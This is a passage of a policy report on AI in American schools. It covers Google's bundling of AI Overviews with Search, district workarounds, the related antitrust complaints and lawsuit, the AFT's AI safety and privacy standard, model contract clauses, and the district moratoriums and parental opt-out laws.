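|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Classroom, if the administrator does nothing | On, if students already have the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook | Off |
| Google Search, if the administrator does nothing | Available | Off |
| Google Search, if the district refuses AI | Available, but with AI Overviews | Unavailable |

Google had never let schools turn off AI in Search while keeping Search itself. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, in July 2026 an administrator could turn off the Search service for student accounts, but students could still search much as if they had signed out, and they still got AI Overviews. The new policy lets districts remove AI Overviews, but only by removing the search engine too.

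Press accounts differ on how much AI a district has to accept. According to a photo caption in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026), schools have to enable both AI Overviews and Gemini to get Search. Rogelberg's account suggests that administrators turn on each product separately, but that Search always includes AI Overviews and AI Mode. Rogelberg's account fits Google's post better, since the post lists Search and the Gemini products separately. If it is right, a district could have Search without Gemini, but every student who searched could get AI-written answers.

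Google is responding to worries about those answers by adding Guided Learning to Search for student accounts. If a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report, Search is supposed to take her through it step by step. Google planned to start with a pilot in selected American schools in November and expand after hearing from teachers.

Guided Learning could be an improvement on a finished answer at the top of the page. But it applies only when Google's systems detect certain kinds of homework help, so other searches may still produce an ordinary summary. It also doesn't help a district that has decided its younger students shouldn't use generative AI, because it is itself generative AI.

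### Schools look for ways around Google

Los Angeles found its own way to remove the summaries. The district had disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year, but AI Overviews remained. On Friday, November 13, parents from a group called Schools Beyond Screens LA raised the issue at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on district devices.

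The district did not announce the block. According to ABC News, it confirmed the change after the parents' group collected videos of students' laptop screens to check what had happened. Its statement described the block as a temporary suspension to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe." *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles used an app from another company. Fairfax County, a large Virginia district, built a browser plug-in that removes the summaries.

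These blocks suggest that Google exaggerates when it says it can't take AI out of Search. Search surely relies on AI in ways no district objects to, such as interpreting misspelled queries, but districts do object to the AI-written paragraph above the results, which Los Angeles removed over a weekend. Google may mean that a separate version for schools would be expensive to maintain, which is more plausible. Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that Google seemed to be streamlining its products and was surely reducing its costs.

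Blocking software is still less reliable than a switch from Google would be. Google can redesign the results page, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and the AI summaries may reappear until somebody updates the software. The software also has to read the page it alters, so its maker may be able to see what every student searches for, and the district has another vendor to vet. From 2027, the district would have to turn on Search, including its AI, before it could block the AI.

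*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reported on December 7 that Chicago and Los Angeles were resisting Google's policy and that software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround. ABC News reports that other districts are considering dropping Google altogether unless it provides a permanent workaround.

Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage." She noted that the announcement came soon after the country's two largest districts restricted students' use of AI. The timing is consistent with both her explanation and Google's, since the company had heard complaints all fall that Gemini was on by default. But Google could have addressed those complaints without attaching any condition to Search.

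### The antitrust argument

Bundling means supplying two products only together, and it is often legal. It can violate American antitrust law when a company that dominates one market uses that power to make customers take a second product, which lawyers call tying. Anyone alleging tying generally has to show that the products are separate, that the company has power in the market for the first, and that the arrangement hurts competition in the market for the second.

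In a November 9 letter to Google's parent company, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that Google shouldn't use its dominance in education technology to force AI on students, according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*. He demanded that the company reverse its AI policy for schools. He also asked the company to hand over any research it had on whether these features are safe and how they affect students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026).

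Democratic Representatives Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate whether Google was using its dominance in search "to coerce schools." In their letter, quoted in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), they claim that Google could "leap-frog" rival sellers of AI tutoring by building Guided Learning into products that millions of students already use.

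The argument based on Google's power in search already has some legal support, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market. Google's dominance in schools would need separate proof, but it better explains why districts feel trapped. They could switch search engines fairly easily but would struggle to replace everything else they get from Google.

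The hardest part may be showing that Google is tying two products together. Google can argue that a summary is part of a modern search engine, like spelling correction, and judges are often reluctant to redesign software. The critics' best reply is that districts want search without summaries, since Los Angeles and Fairfax took steps to separate them. Guided Learning is more clearly a separate product, because companies such as SchoolAI already sell AI tutoring to schools. If Google puts a free tutor inside Search and a district can't have Search without it, those companies have a reasonable complaint.

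Google denies forcing anything on anyone. It described the November change as offering schools "more choice, not less," and it says schools control the technology in their classrooms. That is true of the Gemini products, which will stay off unless a district turns them on. It is misleading about Search, because Google doesn't offer the choice that Los Angeles and New York want.

The agencies don't have to act on a letter from members of Congress, and even a successful investigation could take years. In his letter, Markey asked Google for something it could do immediately, but he can't make the company agree.

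### The parents' lawsuit

On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are asking the court to order Google to disable the AI features in its education products and are not seeking damages, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the organizations that brought the case.

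The complaint accuses Google of using a monopoly to coerce schools, but as the lawyers describe it, the case rests largely on safety. They allege that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products that harm children's minds, education and privacy. That would be harder to prove than bundling. The parents would presumably need evidence of how these features affect students, and young children have been using Gemini in classrooms for only a matter of months. Google said it would review the claims and that its tools are "designed to support classroom learning."

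If the parents won everything they asked for, no district could give its students Google's AI, even in high schools that want it. The court would be making a decision that procurement leaves to each district. A narrower order requiring Google to offer Search without AI would solve the districts' immediate problem and let them decide the rest.

### What it would cost to refuse

In Brookfield, an invented district, the board promised parents that students wouldn't have a chatbot. The district has 100 teachers, one technician, and 1,500 students who each have a Chromebook. It uses Google Classroom and Google Docs for nearly all its assignments.

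If Brookfield gives up only Google Search, the switch should take little work. Chromebooks work with other search engines, and the technician can set a new one for every student. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, warns that a district must first check an alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with the school's systems. Some rivals also put AI answers above their results, so an unchecked switch could leave Brookfield with the same problem. The checks and the change might take the technician a week or two. Students might also get worse search results, which is harder to estimate than the technician's time.

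Leaving Classroom and Docs would be a much bigger job. Each teacher would have to move lessons, rebuild assignments, fix broken links and learn a new system. If that took 20 hours each, it would come to 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee. Students would have to move their files, and the technician would have to set up every account again. Brookfield would probably end up with Microsoft, which keeps Copilot off for students by default but has its own AI to promote.

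Replacing the Chromebooks would cost $525,000, assuming $350 each. Brookfield could replace them gradually, or perhaps keep them, because a Chromebook can open another company's office software in its browser. Replacing a quarter of the laptops each year as they wore out would cost about $131,000 a year, most of which the district would have spent on new Chromebooks anyway. But for a few years, teachers would have two kinds of laptop in the same classroom.

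The condition Google announced in November applies only to Search, so even a small district could refuse it. Refusing a similar condition on Docs or Classroom would be much harder. Google has not announced one, but it already offers Gemini features inside Docs to adults, and it could one day describe those as "deeply integrated" too.

A large district can threaten to leave more credibly than a small one. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, told the board's AI committee that the district isn't bound to Google's products if the changes don't fit its priorities, and the audience applauded. Los Angeles has half a million students, and other districts might follow it. But moving those students off Google's products would be an enormous project, as Google knows. According to the parents' lawsuit, about 80% of American classrooms use Chromebooks, so few districts could refuse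 Google's terms without some disruption.

### Contract clauses on later changes

A district can try to negotiate clauses covering later product changes before it signs a contract. Three such clauses would have been relevant to Google's changes in 2026, and a fourth, banning bundling, would also have been useful. The table assumes that Google had agreed to them.

| Clause | Gemini in Classroom, August 2026 | Search only with AI, 2027 |
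|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to turn it off before students arrived | Little help, since Google announced the change in advance |
| Consent to new features | Off until the district agreed | Little help, since the district can already refuse |
| Frozen feature list | Off until the district agreed to add it | Search stays available, if it is on the list |
| No bundling | No effect | Search stays available without AI |

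A notice clause should name the person who receives the notice and set a minimum period, perhaps 90 days, that doesn't fall mostly in the summer. It should also require the vendor to explain which ages will get the feature, what its default will be and what data it will collect. A post on a company blog wouldn't count as notice. This is the easiest clause for a vendor to accept, because it can write one explanation for all its customers. But a district that receives notice still needs somebody with time to act on it.

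Under a consent clause, a new student-facing feature stays off until the district agrees to it in writing. Google wouldn't have needed to build anything to comply with such a clause for Gemini in Classroom, because the switch already existed and the dispute was only about whether it should start on or off. The clause has to cover new age groups as well as new features. Otherwise Google could argue that Gemini in Classroom was an old feature that had just become available to more people.

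A frozen feature list is an appendix to the contract that names everything students can use. The vendor may repair those features but can't add or remove any without the district's agreement. A company with millions of users won't keep an old version of its software running for one district, so in practice the clause would mean listed features stay available and new ones arrive switched off. The list also has to cover the right products. Google classifies Search as an additional service, so a list limited to core services would have left it out.

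A clause against bundling would bar the vendor from making a district accept a new service in order to keep an existing one. Few districts would have thought to ask for this before November 2026. It is the only one of the four clauses aimed directly at what Google did with Search, and probably the one that a vendor with several popular products will resist most.

All of these clauses need a remedy other than a refund, since the product is free. Extra time would probably be the most useful. The vendor could agree to make major changes only between school years, and to let a district that rejects a change keep the existing service until the following summer. Google's new policy is due to take effect in the middle of a school year. An extra six months would let Brookfield choose another search engine without interrupting research projects.

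Small districts have little chance of getting Google to sign a contract that requires their consent to product changes, because they use a free service on standard terms. They will do better with a company like Coursemojo, which needs each sale. But requiring consent for every change could delay improvements like those Coursemojo made during the school year in response to complaints from Allentown's students and teachers. It makes more sense to require consent only for larger changes, such as adding an open-ended chatbot, opening the product to a younger age group or sharing student data with a new company.

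A list of features also doesn't determine which AI model runs them. A vendor can replace the model overnight, and the same button may then give a child different answers. Freezing the model would often be a mistake, because the newer one may handle a distressed student better and vendors eventually retire old models. But a district can require the vendor to report any replacement, so that the district can retest the questions it cares about.

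## What AI safety terms a contract can contain

A small district would struggle to write its own AI contract terms, but since the fall of 2026 it has been able to borrow some. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, runs the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains educators in AI. In September the academy and Microsoft signed the academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), and Anthropic signed its own copy in November. The standard's ten principles cover training, data collection, data ownership, human oversight, accountability, security, information for families, fairness, new features and what happens to data after a contract ends.

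The union wanted a contract because it thought the law was inadequate. Its president, Randi Weingarten, argued that federal privacy laws "never envisioned the advent of AI," according to the AFT. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that she called anything short of legally enforceable terms "simply a wish list."

### How a district gets the terms

The standard is an agreement between each company and the academy, so a district can't enforce it until the company adds the terms to the district's own contract. Since November 1, Microsoft has offered to do this through a rider, a set of extra terms added to an existing contract. Districts don't have to renegotiate or wait for renewal, according to Microsoft's fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*. The rider can use different wording as long as its protections are at least as strong.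 It should specify which document prevails if the rider and the older contract conflict.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic, like the one with Microsoft, applies the principles to products supplied to a customer "who has opted in." Some public statements have nonetheless made adoption sound automatic. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the protections would take effect in every district the company works with, even if the district did nothing, according to Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*. The AFT (2026) announced that its deal with Anthropic made the terms enforceable "in thousands of U.S. K-12 schools." The companies may choose to treat every district as protected, but a district in a dispute will still want a signed rider.

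Few districts seem to have asked for one. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber in early December that about two dozen had expressed interest. There are thousands of districts, but the offer was only a month old. The number with enforceable terms may be smaller, because some interested districts may not have signed.

The district also has work to do after signing. The academy's checklist for its own use of an AI product has 25 steps before launch, including setting deletion rules, reviewing the vendor's crisis protocols and testing whether data can be exported. A district could use the same list, but one with only a single technician would need help.

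### Which products the terms cover

The standard covers generative AI services or features that are "primarily designed and marketed for use by students, educators and administrators" and that people sign in to under an agreement between the school or district and the vendor. The definition excludes general-purpose products for search, office work, communication and software development, even if schools use them. When vendors have added AI to a product a district already had, it has most often been one of these.

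| Product | Do the terms cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews in Google Search | No | Google hasn't signed, and the definition excludes general-purpose search |
| Gemini in Google Classroom | No, but they probably would if Google signed | Google built it for students and teachers |
| Microsoft's Study and Learn agent | Probably | Microsoft built it for students |
| Ordinary Microsoft Copilot Chat | Unclear | It is a workplace assistant that Microsoft also offers to schools |
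| Claude for Teachers | Yes, if the district has an agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic built it for educators |
| Claude on a personal account | No | The school has no agreement covering it |
| Another company's tutor built on Claude | Not through Anthropic's signature | The tutor is the other company's product |

Copilot is the most awkward case because a student could start in Study and Learn, switch to ordinary Copilot in the same window, and perhaps lose the standard's protection without noticing. Microsoft's new control that locks students into Study and Learn would also help keep their use covered by the contract. A district's ordinary privacy agreement with Microsoft may still cover Copilot, but it may lack the standard's rules on companions and agents.

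Microsoft could argue that this reading is too narrow, since it sells Copilot Chat to schools and explains it to families. The academy's paperwork also lists security certificates for the whole Microsoft 365 suite. But a district shouldn't have to rely on that argument when it can name Copilot in its rider.

Anthropic's safeguards concern Claude for Teachers, Sparks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*. The product is free for verified educators, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude for Teachers*. A teacher can therefore sign up without involving her district, and the definition may then not cover her account. Students don't use the product, so the standard's rules on student companions have little effect on it. The standard's data rules matter more because teachers upload students' work. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in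 August that uploading this work without additional district approval might violate FERPA.

The definition also leaves out AI that isn't generative. The Federation of American Scientists describes a security camera system at a Baltimore County school that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. A district buying that system would need separate terms.

### The ban on training

A vendor that follows the standard may not train or otherwise improve any AI model with what students and staff type, upload or receive in reply. The ban also covers its subcontractors, data it collected before signing and data with names removed. It continues indefinitely after the contract ends. This is stricter than California's new law, which can allow training on anonymized student data.

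The ban has an exception for safety. A vendor may use student data to detect or prevent problems such as self-harm, grooming, bullying and hacking, and to improve the software that does this. It must use as little data as it reasonably can and keep the data only as long as it needs to. If anyone challenges the use, the vendor has to prove it met these conditions.

The vendor couldn't use the 12-year-old's message about her parents' separation to make its school chatbot write better essays, but it might be able to use the message to improve a filter that recognizes distressed students. This exception seems reasonable, because a filter tested only on adults' messages may not recognize how children describe their problems. But the vendor may build the filter into a larger model that does other things, and an outsider would have trouble checking that the girl's message improved only the filter.

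The standard also lets a vendor improve products using "telemetry," technical data about how people use a product, with identifying details removed. The vendor can't train generative AI on this data, but the wording may let it train other models, such as one that predicts which buttons students will press.

Sparks warns that AI can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. In her example, a student's essay mentions a family fight in Maine, and a teacher separately asks for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip there. Together, the two could identify the family. Under the standard, both count as protected content rather than telemetry, so the danger arises mainly if a vendor misclassifies them.

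A district can't watch a company train a model, but it can ask for the annual statement, signed by a senior officer, that the vendor must give the academy on request. It can also ask for the records of how the vendor used the safety exception. A false statement would be valuable evidence in a lawsuit, but someone would first have to discover it was false. A district could plant an invented fact in a chat and later ask the vendor's public chatbot about it, but this is a weak test of whether the vendor trained on the chat, because models often don't memorize something that appears only once in their training data.

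### Companions, agents and human decisions

Student privacy laws mostly don't cover what a chatbot tells a child, but the standard sets some limits. It bars vendors from offering "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" designed to make students emotionally attached, simulate friendship, encourage students to disclose sensitive information, or keep them engaged longer than the learning task requires.

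A clause that bars the vendor from designing a companion chatbot may not cover every harmful reply. If the chatbot told a 12-year-old that it understood her better than her parents did, the vendor could answer that it had never designed a companion and that the model had produced a bad response. A district would have a stronger case if its clause covered what the chatbot tells students. Staff could easily check compliance by signing in with a test student account, sending messages that a lonely student might write, and saving the replies.

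The other rules about answers are weaker. A vendor must evaluate how it reduces risks from content about suicide, abuse, sex and violence, and must have a crisis protocol, but the standard sets no minimum score for its product. Factual mistakes don't break the rules as long as the vendor keeps reasonable safeguards and corrects significant problems when it learns of them. Under the standard, SchoolAI could probably have defended its Anne Frank chatbot's omissions, provided it fixed them after complaints.

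Agents need different rules because they act for a student instead of only answering her. An agent might send an email, submit an assignment or buy something. The district must be able to turn agents off. An agent that can act outside the vendor's systems with real consequences must stay off for students until an administrator enables it. The vendor must also limit the agent's permissions, provide for human oversight and log everything the agent does.

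An agent that emailed a student's coach through an outside service would therefore be off by default, but one that submitted her homework in Microsoft Teams might not be, because the action would stay within Microsoft's systems. The standard also requires explicit district approval for "any such capability," an ambiguous phrase that might cover the homework agent too. A district could avoid the ambiguity by requiring every student agent to be off by default. The log would then show whether an agent had acted without approval.

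The standard generally prohibits AI from making decisions for teachers or students without meaningful human review or prior approval. It also lists more specific forbidden uses, including grading without human review, automated discipline, automated placement in special education and psychological assessment. But the academy's only promise about that list is to teach it to educators. A district that wants to forbid these uses has to do so in its own contract or staff policy.

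### Collection, memory and deletion

Vendors may collect only the data they strictly need to deliver the product. Without the district's written approval, they may not log students' keystrokes, build long-term profiles or collect biometric data such as voiceprints. Microsoft has an exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practice public speaking. The exemption is sensible because students start the exercises themselves and the tools have to process their speech to coach them.

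Parental consent usually remains the district's job, so a district can't assume that the rider takes care of COPPA. Microsoft describes itself as a "processor," which handles data on the district's instructions. In that role, it leaves the district to get any consent the law requires for children under 13, or to turn off the product for them. Microsoft only has to provide a way to record who has consented.

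A chatbot with memory saves facts about a user between conversations. It might helpfully remember that a student reads slowly and choose shorter texts for her, but it might also bring up her parents' separation six months after she mentioned it. Under the standard, the district can turn memory off, and students must be able to see what the chatbot has saved, delete it permanently and use the product without memory. Younger students' parents can do this through the district. A technician could test deletion by telling the chatbot an invented fact in a test account, deleting the saved memory and asking about the fact the next day.

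After a district asks for deletion, a vendor has up to 180 days to erase data from its active systems, and backups may also last up to 180 days. By contrast, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* commit the company to deleting data within 30 days after a contract ends, with some exceptions. The standard doesn't replace stronger protections a district already has, so a district should keep any shorter deadline when it adds the rider.

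### Security and notice of breaches

Some of the security terms address the failures behind the PowerSchool and Illuminate breaches. Vendors must require a second proof of identity from any staff who can access protected data, and must end departing employees' access within 24 hours. Subcontractors must meet the same security standards.

But the districts suing PowerSchool allege that it had already promised much of this and didn't do it. A district therefore needs evidence, and can ask for the outside auditor's latest report and the results of the annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems. When Microsoft signed its two-year agreement with the academy, its certificates for general security and privacy were current, but it had none for how it manages AI. It hopes to get one by the end of 2027, only about eight months before the agreement expires.

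The vendor must tell the district about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. That deadline would not have helped PowerSchool's customers in time, because it starts when the vendor finds out, and PowerSchool allegedly heard of the theft from the thieves. Anthropic's terms give it 48 hours. In either case, a district could compare the date of the notice with the vendor's incident records.

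The standard contradicts itself on how long the duty to report breaches lasts after a contract ends. One principle keeps the duty in force for as long as the vendor or a subcontractor holds the data, but another lets it end after two years even if the vendor still has the data. A district should copy the longer duty into its rider.

### Families, fairness and new features

Within 90 days of signing, a vendor must publish a plain-language guide for educators and families. Microsoft published its guide, *Understanding AI for Schools*, on December 2, four days before the deadline. According to THE Journal, the guide explains how the company's education products work and what administrators can control. A district can easily check whether a guide exists, but it could learn more by asking a few parents to read the guide and then explain which features their children have.

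The standard requires vendors to test their products with different groups of students. Vendors can still sell a product that works much worse for students learning English, as long as they disclose the problem and present a plan to fix it. A district should therefore ask for each group's results and try the product with its own students' writing.

Each vendor must also pay for an independent study of fairness and accessibility within a year, and can't choose the researchers or block publication. These studies could produce evidence that few districts could afford to gather on their own, although the researchers may have to work without real student data.

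Only the academy can enforce the requirements to publish the family materials and fund the study, so a district couldn't sue if Microsoft never paid for the study. Microsoft's fact sheet therefore overstates districts' rights when it describes the ten principles as "contractually enforceable protections for schools."

The standard gives districts notice of new features and the ability to change settings. It doesn't require significant features to stay off until a district agrees to them, and a notice on a website can be enough. Google could probably have satisfied these terms when it opened Gemini in Classroom to children. The academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices," but the principles don't set a number of days.

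### Remedies and the two-year term

Once the terms are in its contract, a district can sue for damages, or terminate the contract if the vendor doesn't fix a serious violation. But the standard leaves the amount of damages to the rest of the contract. Anthropic's school terms limit most damages to $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. If those terms govern a district's free use of Claude for Teachers, the district could normally recover at most $100, which wouldn't pay for a letter to every family after a breach. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, but a district would be wise to negotiate a higher one.

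The AFT negotiated a term that requires the vendor to defend the union and its academy, and pay the damages, if a district or a student sues them over a covered product. The standard doesn't offer districts the same protection when a parent sues them.

The standard also gives districts no general right to inspect a vendor. It relies mostly on outside certificates and on documents that the academy can request. Anthropic's ordinary terms are better on this point because they let a district audit the company's compliance about once a year. The district has to pay for the audit, so the right is most useful to large districts or groups of small ones.

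The academy can expel a vendor from the standard and announce the expulsion, but it must first discuss the problem with the vendor and allow a reasonable time to fix it. It can't expel a vendor that is still working diligently on a fix. In an emergency, the academy, the union or a district can go straight to court to stop ongoing harm. A court order may be a district's best remedy for a training violation, since paying damages doesn't remove a child's essay from a model.

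The academy's agreements last two years unless both sides renew them, and a vendor can withdraw earlier with 60 days' notice. The training ban still applies afterward, and expelling a vendor doesn't cancel terms already in a district's contract. The standard is less explicit about whether a district's other terms continue if the vendor withdraws, so the rider should state that they last as long as the district uses the product.

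### Who has signed and who objects

Google, the largest supplier of school technology, hasn't signed. Gecker (2026), in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*, reports that Weingarten told Google about the standard before the announcement, but the company didn't answer a question about offering similar protections. OpenAI said in September that it looked forward to finalizing its own agreement, but Keierleber's December article named only Anthropic as joining Microsoft. Smaller companies also sell schools thousands of AI-driven products, and a district can ask them for the same terms.

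The academy is supposed to hold Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to account, but it depends on their money. They backed its 2025 launch with $23 million over five years. Critics of the training program called it "a gigantic public experiment that no one has asked for," according to The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025). The funding doesn't make the terms worthless, but it gives districts a good reason to get their own enforcement rights instead of relying on the academy to expel a funder.

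Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that this was far from the first industry-led effort. In 2025, commenting on an earlier pledge by AI companies, she had told Education Week that she wanted "fewer pledges and more proactive action." The rider improves on the old Student Privacy Pledge because a district that adopts it can sue. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology hopes it will spare districts from negotiating alone with large companies. Bargaining power has often depended on a district's budget, so small districts would benefit most.

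Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for New York City's restrictions on student AI, called the standard "a giant nothingburger." She thinks it fails to address AI's effects on children's well-being and learning. Her criticism is too harsh on well-being, since the standard has rules on companions and crises. But she is largely right about learning, because a vendor could comply with all ten principles without showing that its product helps students learn.

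Spelhaug accepts that AI can hinder learning when schools use it casually, and presents the standard as a way to "raise the bar." Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's online safety group, worries that schools will treat good privacy terms as a reason to use a product. The union itself hasn't treated them that way. Michael Mulgrew, who leads its New York City affiliate, supports both the standard and the city's ban on student use of AI through eighth grade.

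### Model clauses

A district could start with the clauses below, which keep the standard's most useful terms and fill some of its gaps. A lawyer would need to adapt them to state law. The clause on learning draws on *Sample School Board Policy AI Issues* from the National Education Association, another teachers' union, which recommends using unproven AI tools only in trials that collect evidence.

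| Clause | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| **Scope.** These terms cover every generative AI feature that students or staff can use through a district account, including features in search and office software. | The vendor refuses to apply the terms to a feature that a test account can open. |
| **Training.** The vendor and its suppliers will not use our students' or staff's content to train or improve any AI model, even without names. They may use it to improve a safety filter if they tell us what they used and why. | Training records include our data, or the vendor used data for a filter without telling us. |
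| **Companions.** The chatbot will not claim to be a student's friend, encourage her to rely on it emotionally or discourage her from talking to an adult. | A saved conversation or a test with a student account contains such a reply. |
| **Agents.** AI will not send, submit, buy or change anything for a student unless the district has enabled that action and a person approves it each time. | The activity log shows an action without both approvals. |
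| **Memory.** Memory starts off. If the district turns it on, students can see and delete everything saved about them. | The chatbot recalls a fact from an earlier conversation while memory is off, or after someone deleted the fact. |
| **Deletion.** The vendor will delete data within 30 days of our request, including backups, and confirm it in writing. | An export or inspection after the deadline finds the data. |
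| **Breach notice.** The vendor will tell us within 72 hours of suspecting a breach, for as long as it or a supplier holds our data. | Incident records show that the vendor suspected a breach more than 72 hours before telling us. |
| **Learning.** If the vendor has no good evidence that its product helps students like ours, we will use it only in a trial with an end date and an agreed measure of success. | The vendor fails to supply the agreed results, or keeps student access on after the trial ends. |
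| **Inspection and remedies.** We may inspect the relevant records once a year and after any suspected violation. The vendor will pay the costs of a violation up to an agreed sum, which its insurance must cover. | The vendor withholds records, lets its insurance lapse or refuses to pay costs it owes. |

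## Opt-outs for a district, a family or a student

Even when a product has good contract terms, some people won't want children to use it. A district can refuse a class of tools for all its students, a parent can refuse for one child, or a student can decline to use a chatbot during a lesson. A district's ban takes no effort from families, but a parent or student who refuses alone depends on the school to provide another way to do the work.

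### The moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest American districts both announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI on September 2, 2026.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Preschool to eighth grade, with limited use in high school | All grades |
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Main method | Turning off AI features or removing products | Blocking software on district devices |
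| Teachers' own use | Allowed for planning, but not for grading | Allowed |
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |

New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the NYC Mayor's Office. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), a transcript from the same office, Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that young children need to work with teachers and wrestle with hard problems themselves. He said he had not yet seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit.

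The policy has exceptions. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual support plans, which the law requires the city to provide regardless of its AI policy. A student with severe cerebral palsy, for example, can still type with eye-tracking software. Students learning English keep the tools they need, and high school students can use AI in career courses under a teacher's supervision.

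The five high school pilots are limited to 50,000 students and five classes per school, and each student can join only one. Hidalgo (2026) reports in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* that ChatGPT, Claude, similar services and companion chatbots stay blocked in every grade. New York City Public Schools promises guidance to families whose children are in a pilot class, but its policy page doesn't mention asking for their permission.

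New York carries out the ban largely through the products it already uses. Officials said they would disable the AI in more than 38 of them or stop using them, and an adviser to Mayor Mamdani named the reading tutor Amira and products from the publisher HMH among those affected. If a vendor offers no way to turn the AI off, the city removes the whole product, which gives vendors a strong reason to add one. But the city didn't name all the products when it announced the policy, as Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) pointed out, so a parent couldn't check whether a child's reading program was one of them. Mamdani said he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers to follow the rules when asked how the city would enforce them in classrooms.

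Administrators in Los Angeles banned student use of AI on their own authority, reasoning that a ban was in the spirit of the school board's June vote to limit screen time. Board members learned about it at a committee meeting, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). One member, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) explains that this policy let students aged 13 or older use approved AI tools after lessons on digital citizenship. Another member, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the ban but was uncomfortable that the board had never authorized it. Administrators could presumably lift the ban without a board vote too.

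The district said it needed time to review how schools use AI and what safeguards they have. Its ban doesn't cover students' own devices, though the technology office can track AI use on them if a student is logged in to a district account.

Both districts have reversed a ban before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but within months New York's chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, expects organized opposition if they back down again. New York's parent groups had wanted a two-year moratorium, but Mamdani chose one year so that the city could examine the results first. An advisory coalition is due to report in April 2027.

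No district can block every trace of generative AI. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that some predictive text, some translation apps and the layout tools in presentation software now use it. He expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" where nobody is sure whether a ban applies. Kelly Clancy, who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called it "a lazy argument" to conclude that schools shouldn't try. She is right that a ban doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Blocking chatbots that write essays makes a large difference to a seventh grader's homework, even if her presentation software still uses AI to lay out slides.

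### What rights parents have

If a district has not banned an AI tool, federal privacy law gives parents few ways to refuse it, because the school can usually share a child's data with the vendor without asking the parents.

The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), in effect since July, lets a parent opt a child out of student-facing AI at any time by written notice. The school may not penalize the child academically or deny her core lessons. At least once a year, it must also send parents a list of all its AI tools, with the vendors, the data they collect, how far they share it and what each tool is for. This list may prove as valuable as the right to opt out, because parents can't refuse a tool they don't know about.

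Oklahoma's act protects an opted-out child's access to core content, but it doesn't require an equivalent assignment or require the vendor to delete what she has already typed. Another provision could restrict AI more than the opt-out does. It requires an educator to review AI output "prior to use in instruction, feedback, assessment, or decision-making," and no teacher can read thirty live chatbot conversations before the students do. On a strict reading, an ordinary AI tutor would be unlawful even if no parent objected.

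Lawmakers in other states have proposed different versions. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in teaching across 27 states by June 10, 11 of which had become law. A South Carolina bill would require a parent's written consent before a child uses AI and let parents sue over violations. Florida's SB 482 had an opt-in in one Senate version and an opt-out in another. The opt-out version would require a comparable activity, without penalty, for each child who refused, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* by the law firm RumbergerKirk. An Illinois bill listed by the legislation tracker MultiState would let families refuse both AI grading and school technology.

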